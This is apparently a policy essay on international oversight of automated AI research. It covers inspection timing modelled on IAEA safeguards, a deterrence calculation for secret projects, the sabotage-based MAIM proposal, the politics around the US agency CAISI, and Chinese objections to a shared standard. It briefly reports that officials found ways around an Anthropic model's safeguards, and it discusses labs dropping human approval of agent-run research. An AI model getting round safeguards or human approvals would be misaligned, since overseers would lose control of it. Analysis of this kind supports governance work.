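Assessors whom a company admits voluntarily cost far less than a treaty inspectorate and intrude only as far as the company allows. But the company can choose them, limit what they see and decline to invite them back after a critical report. Foreign governments would have even less reason to trust the result. Safeguards could be fairly simple. A safety institute could assign the assessors, the standard could guarantee them a minimum level of access, and specialists from other countries could observe.

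### How early is early enough?

Even accurate inspectors can arrive too late. Nuclear safeguards aim for "timely detection", and the IAEA starts by estimating how long a country would need to turn its material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from compounds of these metals, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) says the shortest estimate fits the history of the Hiroshima bomb, because Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less.

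The agency's detection goals follow roughly the same order:

- One month for unirradiated material that a country could use directly in a bomb.
- Three months for the same kind of material in irradiated fuel.
- One year for material that needs further processing, such as low-enriched uranium.

The agency may allow itself longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling, since a country that started with metal could finish the parts well within a month. He also thinks a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The agency's staff would not have time to write their report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council. Tight budgets and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

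A standard for AI could copy the method without the numbers. Inspectors would estimate how long each laboratory would need to get from permitted work to a dangerous system, and would visit the laboratories with the shortest estimates most often. A laboratory where people make most research decisions is like a country with low-enriched uranium. One whose agents run nearly the whole research loop, with people only approving the results, is more like a country with plutonium metal, because it could break the rules just by dropping the approvals.

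Nobody knows the conversion times for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, by most projections, fully automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They are responding to David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, who argued that the process could take only days to weeks. If he is right, even monthly inspections would be too infrequent.

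### What penalty would deter a breach?

A simple calculation shows why the length of a breach matters so much. Suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that it stays hidden is then:

for 12 months: 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07, or 7 per cent

for 3 months: 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or 51 per cent

Call this chance q. A government that cheats gains G if it finishes the project undetected and suffers a penalty P if someone catches it first. On average it gains qG and loses (1 − q)P, so cheating doesn't pay if:

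P > G × q ÷ (1 − q)

To deter the 12-month breach, the penalty has to exceed only about 7 per cent of the gain, but to deter the three-month breach it has to exceed 105 per cent. To make the short breach as risky as the long one, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance of detection from 20 per cent to 59 per cent.

The calculation assumes that each month brings a fresh and equal chance of detection, that detection stops the project immediately, and that the penalty always follows. It also assumes that the government cares only about its average result. Changing the assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

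| Assumption | Penalty needed, 12-month breach | Penalty needed, 3-month breach |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.07 of the gain | 1.05 |
| Other countries need two months to respond | 0.12 | 4.0 |
| Inspectors can never find half of the projects | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| The cheat keeps the gain even if caught | 1.07 | 2.05 |

In the second row, nobody can stop or punish a project that finishes before the response arrives. Inspectors would have to discover a three-month breach in its first month.

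In the third row, half of the projects have perfect cover and the rest face a 40 per cent chance of detection each month. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 20 per cent, but after a year half of all projects remain hidden instead of 7 per cent. This may be the most realistic failure, since inspectors who have missed a secret data centre for six months will probably miss it in the seventh.

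The penalty also has to be believable. If a government sees only an even chance that other countries will impose it, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. For leaders who think that losing the AI race would destroy their country, perhaps no penalty is large enough. But a company that misreports a figure to avoid a human review has much less to gain, and an ordinary fine could deter it.

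Inspectors will sometimes also suspect laboratories that are obeying the rules. If ten such laboratories each had a 2 per cent monthly chance of setting off a false alarm, governments could expect two or three false alarms a year. They would need to investigate each one before punishing anybody, and a breach that lasted only three months would leave very little time to do so.

### Losing access, sanctions and other responses

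Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He examined the reactions of world opinion and of the injured country, including military measures to restore the position it would have had without an agreement. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance in arms control.

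The simplest response to a breach of an AI agreement would be for the wronged country to resume its own research. The threat to do so is believable because the country needs no vote or foreign help to carry it out. But resuming research ends the agreement, and it may come too late to catch a rival already months ahead.

Countries could instead cut the violator off from technology. They could end its access to foreign models and rented chips within days, which would hurt a country without its own laboratories. An embargo on new chips works more slowly, because a country can keep using its existing chips for several years, long enough for either breach in the calculation. Washington already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to withhold. The threat is weaker still against the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands, which make the most important chips and chipmaking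 machines, depend on American protection.

Economic sanctions can impose larger costs. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the executive council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran, most of which ended after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. But reaching that point took years, so sanctions are much better suited to a country that refuses inspectors than to one that is three months from finishing its research.

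### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a harsher kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, and expecting this would discourage everyone from trying. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge number of AIs were engineering the next generation fully autonomously.

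They argue that states already have the means for sabotage. Frontier developers need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. Sabotage also doesn't require the target's consent, so it could back up an agreement that has no other enforcement.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins its critique with detection, because a laboratory moves towards full automation in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of attack would make rivals accept inspections. That argument is circular, because without inspections a government would not know when to carry out the threat.

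MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. This objection seems too strong, because a delay can help a lot. If sabotage turned a three-month project into a 12-month one, other governments would have nine more months to negotiate and apply sanctions.

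Mistakes are a more serious problem. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. They could also miss a real advance, as many people did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If each side fears that the other will strike first, both have a reason to strike early. Spying to monitor a rival's research also looks much like spying to steal it.

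Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not governments adopt their plan. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a change in how a laboratory uses its agents may be harder to notice than a blackout.

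Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may feel that it has little to lose by trying. In the calculation, this puts the penalty close to zero, well below what even the 12-month breach requires. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would face escalation if it carried on.

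That protection could be dangerous. If laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missile threats would be left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how well attackers would do against well-defended AI projects among its open research questions.

The draft treaty also allows sabotage and military force, but only as a last resort. A country that used them would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the executive council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. That promise might hold if the target were a small country's secret data centre, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing keeping it after a strike on its own soil.

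Some researchers would rather reduce what a country can gain by cheating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. If a country could withstand a rival's temporary lead, the rival would gain less by cheating, and a smaller penalty would deter it.

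MIRI would draw the line earlier, at something outsiders can see more easily, such as the concentration of chips in large data centres. If a violator still had 12 months of work ahead at that point instead of three, the penalty needed in the basic calculation would fall by a factor of about 14. But developers would have to stop sooner, while their systems were still useful and before anyone could prove that the next step was dangerous.

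## Would the United States government lead?

Inspections and penalties only work if governments back them, and OpenAI's plan relies most on the United States government. The United States is better able to lead than any other country, but its willingness is much more doubtful, and the agency that would do most of the work has had a bad year.

### What Washington has to lead with

Most frontier developers are American, so Congress could regulate them through ordinary domestic law. The government also has strong control over compute, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and it decides which countries can buy them freely. In November 2026 it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

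The government can also act quickly against a single laboratory. Besides the Commerce Department's temporary restrictions on Anthropic's best models, the Defense Department tried to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk, and a judge ruled the attempt illegal, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. The government can use these powers to keep a model from customers, but not to find out how much of a company's research is done by AI.

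To lead the process, the government would need the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has agreements with frontier developers to test models before release. Most governments never see these models before they are released.

### The state of CAISI

By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

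CAISI's annual budget of $10 million buys very little use of frontier AI. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use more than $7,000 of AI a day at public prices. If six CAISI testers worked at that rate for 240 days, they would spend the agency's whole budget, leaving nothing for salaries. Developers can give testers free access, but CAISI then depends on the generosity of the companies it is testing.

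The agency has lacked steady leadership too. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This may be worse than the small budget for an agency that is supposed to lead shared measurement. Britain's institute can't check its results against American results it never sees, and private exchanges between institutes would not help outside researchers find mistakes.

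Meanwhile, the White House has been taking more control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials were informally reporting to a White House office.

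Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the agency's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. OpenAI had asked for some of this in June, when it wanted CAISI's director to report to a cabinet-level official and the White House to coordinate staff and resources. But OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* also called for "an independent evaluator". A German or Indian official would have to trust CAISI's figures on American companies, which is harder if its staff answer to people whose job includes keeping America ahead.

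CAISI has no basis in statute. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or its research logs, and a future commerce secretary could abolish it in a reorganisation. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the agency in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately in a spending bill.

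### What the administration has said and done

The administration opposed global AI rules long before OpenAI published its plan. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to Fox News. That September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He is now one of the two officials due to oversee CAISI's senior staff.

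In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to pass a single federal standard for AI, warning that varied state rules could slow the technology down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). In December he signed an executive order targeting state AI laws.

In May 2026 President Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on advanced AI a few hours before it was due to start. "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", he said, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a softer version.

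The signed order creates a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. The agencies had until 1 August to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The final order allows up to 30, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance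 before release.

This order is the best evidence that the administration will act on the risks of advanced AI. The government wanted to see the strongest models early, and some developers were unhappy about it. The order is mostly about cyberattacks, but it would probably still identify the right models because the same skills help with hacking and AI research. However, the government would learn little about the research behind a model from thirty days with the finished version.

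Trump dismissed the company heads' call for a slowdown in September. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 19 September he wrote that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, as Ma reported. He promised an "AI Force" to look out for bad behaviour, which he thought existing criminal and civil law could handle.

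OpenAI published its plan two days later, and the next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI. He may not have been thinking of OpenAI, but the timing was bad for the company. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) and *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) both describe him as seeing AI as a race to win.

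Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. He and Trump agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). The same day, he and the company heads signed their voluntary accord, which includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). But by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In October Trump announced the promised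 force under a new name, the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

He repeated his opposition in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but accounts of his words differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the White House press pool's version, in which he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Only the first version leaves room for a strong American law. In both, he also said that AI has "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully.

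Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had sounded more cooperative nine days earlier, when he said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), though the ministry had an obvious interest in presenting him that way.

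### Does Trump oppose what OpenAI proposed?

Taken literally, Trump's statements are compatible with much of OpenAI's September plan. He objects to anything that would "control and stifle" AI, and a voluntary severity scale for incidents would do neither. The administration already measures models under the June order, and Bessent wants to compare testing methods even with China. Officials could present an American-led standard to the president as a way of winning, since foreign developers would be using American definitions.

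His opposition is also less firm than it sounds. In May he rejected an order, then signed one less than two weeks later, after officials had changed the terms.

A president who says "whoever wins AI wins" is unlikely to accept a measurement threshold that would require the leading American laboratory to stop. He might accept one that required human review, provided the developer did the reviewing. An administration with these views could do more harm by leading the process than by staying out of it, because it could steer the other ten countries towards a standard under which developers are measured carefully but never have to act on the results.

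### Why the missing federal law matters

Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier AI safety. Japan could require its developers to report incidents under the standard, but the US government could only ask its developers to do so, even though most of the companies with serious incidents to report are American. Other governments would reasonably wonder why they should legislate first.

A new president can also revoke policies made by executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A country whose own rules relied on those reports would have lost its source of information.

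Even without Congress, the executive branch could make reporting under the standard a condition of federal contracts. That would bind most frontier developers, since they sell to the government or hope to. But a later president could drop this requirement too, and the ruling on Anthropic's blacklisting shows that courts will sometimes stop the executive branch from overstepping its powers.

### What states and the new Congress could change

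Some American states have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is where self-improvement would happen. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI says that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 have requirements in common.

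SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If the safety institutes published a standard next year, the big Californian laboratories would have to address it publicly, even if the federal government did not support it.

A U.S. state cannot sign a treaty, but it can cooperate with foreign governments in other ways. California has linked its carbon market with Quebec's since 2014. The first Trump administration sued to break the link and lost in 2020. California could try something similar with AI, for instance by adopting the same incident scale as Britain and Canada.

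Trump wants to override such laws. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he needs judges or Congress. His party is divided. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said overriding the states would be a "subsidy to Big Tech", Fox News reported.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes that Trump would still have to sign it. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

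A committee can issue subpoenas without Trump's signature or Republican votes. It could demand a laboratory's records on automated research, or ask CAISI's officials under oath why they stopped publishing. Funding CAISI should also be fairly easy. Matching the budget of its British counterpart would cost about $70 million a year, out of a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion, and Congress could put the money in a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

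A full safety law would probably require a bargain, and OpenAI's June blueprint outlines one. Trump would get a single national rule that overrides state laws on frontier safety, and Democrats would get binding duties for developers. The risk is that the two sides agree to override the state laws and then weaken the duties. The United States would then have a weaker claim to lead than it has now, because it would have given up the only binding rules that American laboratories face at home.

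### Could other countries begin without Washington?

OpenAI's best reason for American leadership is access to American laboratories, but other countries can do much of the work of leading the process without providing that access.

| Part of the standard | Can others start without Washington? | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scale for incidents | Yes | Compulsory reports from most US laboratories |
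| Method for measuring AI-led research | Yes | Company records, unless companies volunteer them |
| Tests of released models | Yes | Very little |
| Checks on internal research | Only if a company invites them | Power to compel |
| A duty to halt | No | Authority over US laboratories |

American companies have worked with foreign governments without an American law requiring it. OpenAI points out that American companies have signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers and formed partnerships with Britain's AI Security Institute. Amodei has promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic. If he keeps that promise, outsiders could test a method for measuring automated research at a frontier laboratory without help from CAISI.

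Anthropic could still withdraw that access, and European law doesn't entirely solve this problem. The EU's powers mostly cover models that companies place on the European market, so a research agent used only inside a San Francisco laboratory might fall outside them.

The United States could also obstruct other governments. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A government that depends on American chips would weigh that threat before requiring an American laboratory to open its records. It would have much less reason to fear retaliation for publishing a measurement method.

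The strongest argument for involving Washington is that companies may need an antitrust exemption to slow down together, and foreign governments cannot grant one. In September 2026, AI subscribers sued several companies in California, alleging that the companies' agreement to coordinate a slowdown violated antitrust law and would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking the federal government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had asked in June for legal certainty that would let developers collaborate on safety. Developers need that certainty more for an agreed halt than for shared definitions, which usually worry antitrust lawyers much less.

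The institutes other than CAISI should start on the measurements now. Britain already coordinates their network and has the larger budget, so it could run the drafting. CAISI, whose staff know the American laboratories well, could take part as an ordinary member. Waiting for a more willing president would take too long, because Trump's term ends in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

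## Why might China and other governments resist?

The other institutes could start without the United States, but most of them belong to American allies, and a standard without China would not cover the only serious rivals to the American laboratories. No Chinese official appears to have responded in detail to OpenAI's September plan. Outsiders have to infer China's likely reasons for resisting from speeches, ministry briefings and scholars' commentary, and the evidence is much stronger for some reasons than for others.

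### Would an American standard preserve the American lead?

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would build American best practices and "U.S. values" into its approach to AI models, then spread that approach to other countries. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, treats this as an ambition to set the world's norms. Bessent also said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

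Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong, expects Washington to use talks to push through rules that keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese officials usually make the point more diplomatically. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson said that major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that her colleague Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" when American company heads called for a slowdown in September. That same weekend, Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security, so Beijing had some reason to suspect that restraint was meant mainly for China.

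Whether a standard would preserve the American lead depends on how it works. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead. If everyone must stop at the same level of capability, the Americans stop first and the Chinese catch up six months later. If everyone must stop on the same date, the lead stays at six months. A limit that rises whenever a laboratory shows that its safeguards work would also tend to favour the leader, which would usually be first to apply. Shared measurements, which are most of what OpenAI proposed in September, would neither erase the lead nor protect it.

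At the Security Council session that Altman addressed on 23 September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also called on countries to coordinate their technical standards, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). In the same speech he warned that exclusive "small circles" would split those standards and leave systems incompatible. OpenAI's list of ten partner countries, published two days earlier, does not include China and looks a lot like such a circle.

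### Chip controls

On 16 November the US Commerce Department released new chip controls, which took effect three days later, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

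The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also due to lead the American side in the AI talks with China. Officials in Beijing would probably not treat safety and chips as separate subjects when the same American department handles both.

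China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two governments (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

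The United States has also loosened some of its export controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. By May, the US government had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Fudan researchers blame the conditions, which include a payment to the US government and testing on American soil. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that earlier openings failed because the Chinese government slowed the purchases itself, worried about depending on American technology. China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly a result of its own government's decisions.

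US export controls also give China a reason to resist verification, though its officials are unlikely to state it in public. An accurate chip registry would include smuggled chips, so Chinese owners would be giving the US government a list of companies to punish.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It describes proxy networks, known as "transfer stations", that hid who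 was sending the queries, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Hong Kong China News Agency's *中方：美方指控中企AI蒸餾於事無憑於法無據* (2026) reports that the ministry also argued that distillation helps developing countries catch up. The ministry offered talks on equal terms and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

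Both sides' cases have gaps. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the deception and the breaches of contract, and the ministry's reported reply doesn't address the proxies. The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although they came out in August and September of that year. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the advisory.

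The dispute could also interfere with shared testing. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses". Like distillers, safety testers send a model huge numbers of automated questions, so a Chinese institute testing an American model could easily be mistaken for a distiller. It might then get altered answers and misjudge the model's abilities. To prevent this, testers from every country would need registered accounts that companies agree not to interfere with.

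### Would inspectors expose secrets?

Beijing plausibly fears inspection, but most of the evidence is indirect. The Fudan researchers report that the American requirement to test exported chips in the United States increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. On 24 November, Fu told the Security Council that China opposes using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was speaking about technology in general. Concluding that China would turn inspectors away from its AI laboratories requires a further inference.

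China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Washington would also worry about spying, since American laboratories probably have more valuable secrets to lose. OpenAI's September plan includes no inspectors. Fear of spying is therefore a poor reason to reject a common scale for incidents, though it is a reason to resist a later treaty.

### The UN and open models

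China's preference for the United Nations is much better documented. On 15 September Guo said that no country or company could solve the problems of AI alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Fu has repeated this at the Security Council and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

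China's preference for writing the rules within the UN suits Beijing, since China can veto anything binding in the Security Council. But other governments share it. France's foreign minister, who chaired the September session, also urged countries to write the rules within the UN, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and talks between governments to proceed by consensus, which would let any government block a decision.

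That session also did little to counter the impression that American companies dominate the discussion. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two companies were expected to brief the Council. But the only company heads 尚 and 谭 name as invited speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

China's strength in open-weight models may give it different interests too. Developers around the world build on cheap Chinese models, and the Fudan researchers expect Chinese software tools and cloud services to spread with them. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and uses for AI. A standard that required monitoring after release, which open-weight developers mostly can't do, would therefore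 hurt China's AI exports. This is a reasonable inference, but no Chinese official quoted here makes that argument about OpenAI's plan.

The same strategy could make other parts of the standard less of a burden for China. If Zhu is right about where Chinese companies put their effort, they would reach a threshold for automated research later than American ones, and human review would slow them down less.

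### Why China might cooperate anyway

When Xi met Trump on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Although this does not commit China to any measurement or threshold, human control is the central aim of any rule on recursive self-improvement, and Xi is the one person in China who can settle the country's position.

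On 14 September, the day Guo complained about fear-mongering, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends countermeasures. The next day Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He raised much the same alarm himself, so his complaint seems to have been about who else was raising it and why.

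Lee thinks an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, changed some Chinese officials' minds. They first treated it as hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. Then they began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed. In her view, this gives Beijing "a real incentive" to support an agreement on misuse and crisis communication. Lee is an outside analyst, and the incentive applies more to hacking than to automated research, but a severity scale for incidents would still directly serve that interest.

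Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a statement on red lines for AI with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. One red line ruled out any AI that could copy or improve itself unless people had explicitly approved this and were helping. This is stricter than anything in OpenAI's September plan and close to the rule that people must approve every successor. The signatories spoke for themselves and did not endorse an American-led process, but a Chinese delegation that wanted to support such a rule could cite eminent Chinese experts.

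### What the June order taught America's friends

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reported that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

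The United States blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official later blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched off both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

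Eighteen days is not long, and the US government may have had a good reason. The episode should reassure other countries in one respect, because it showed that the government will stop an American company when it thinks a model is unsafe. The order came closer to a licensing system than anything OpenAI wants in its standard.

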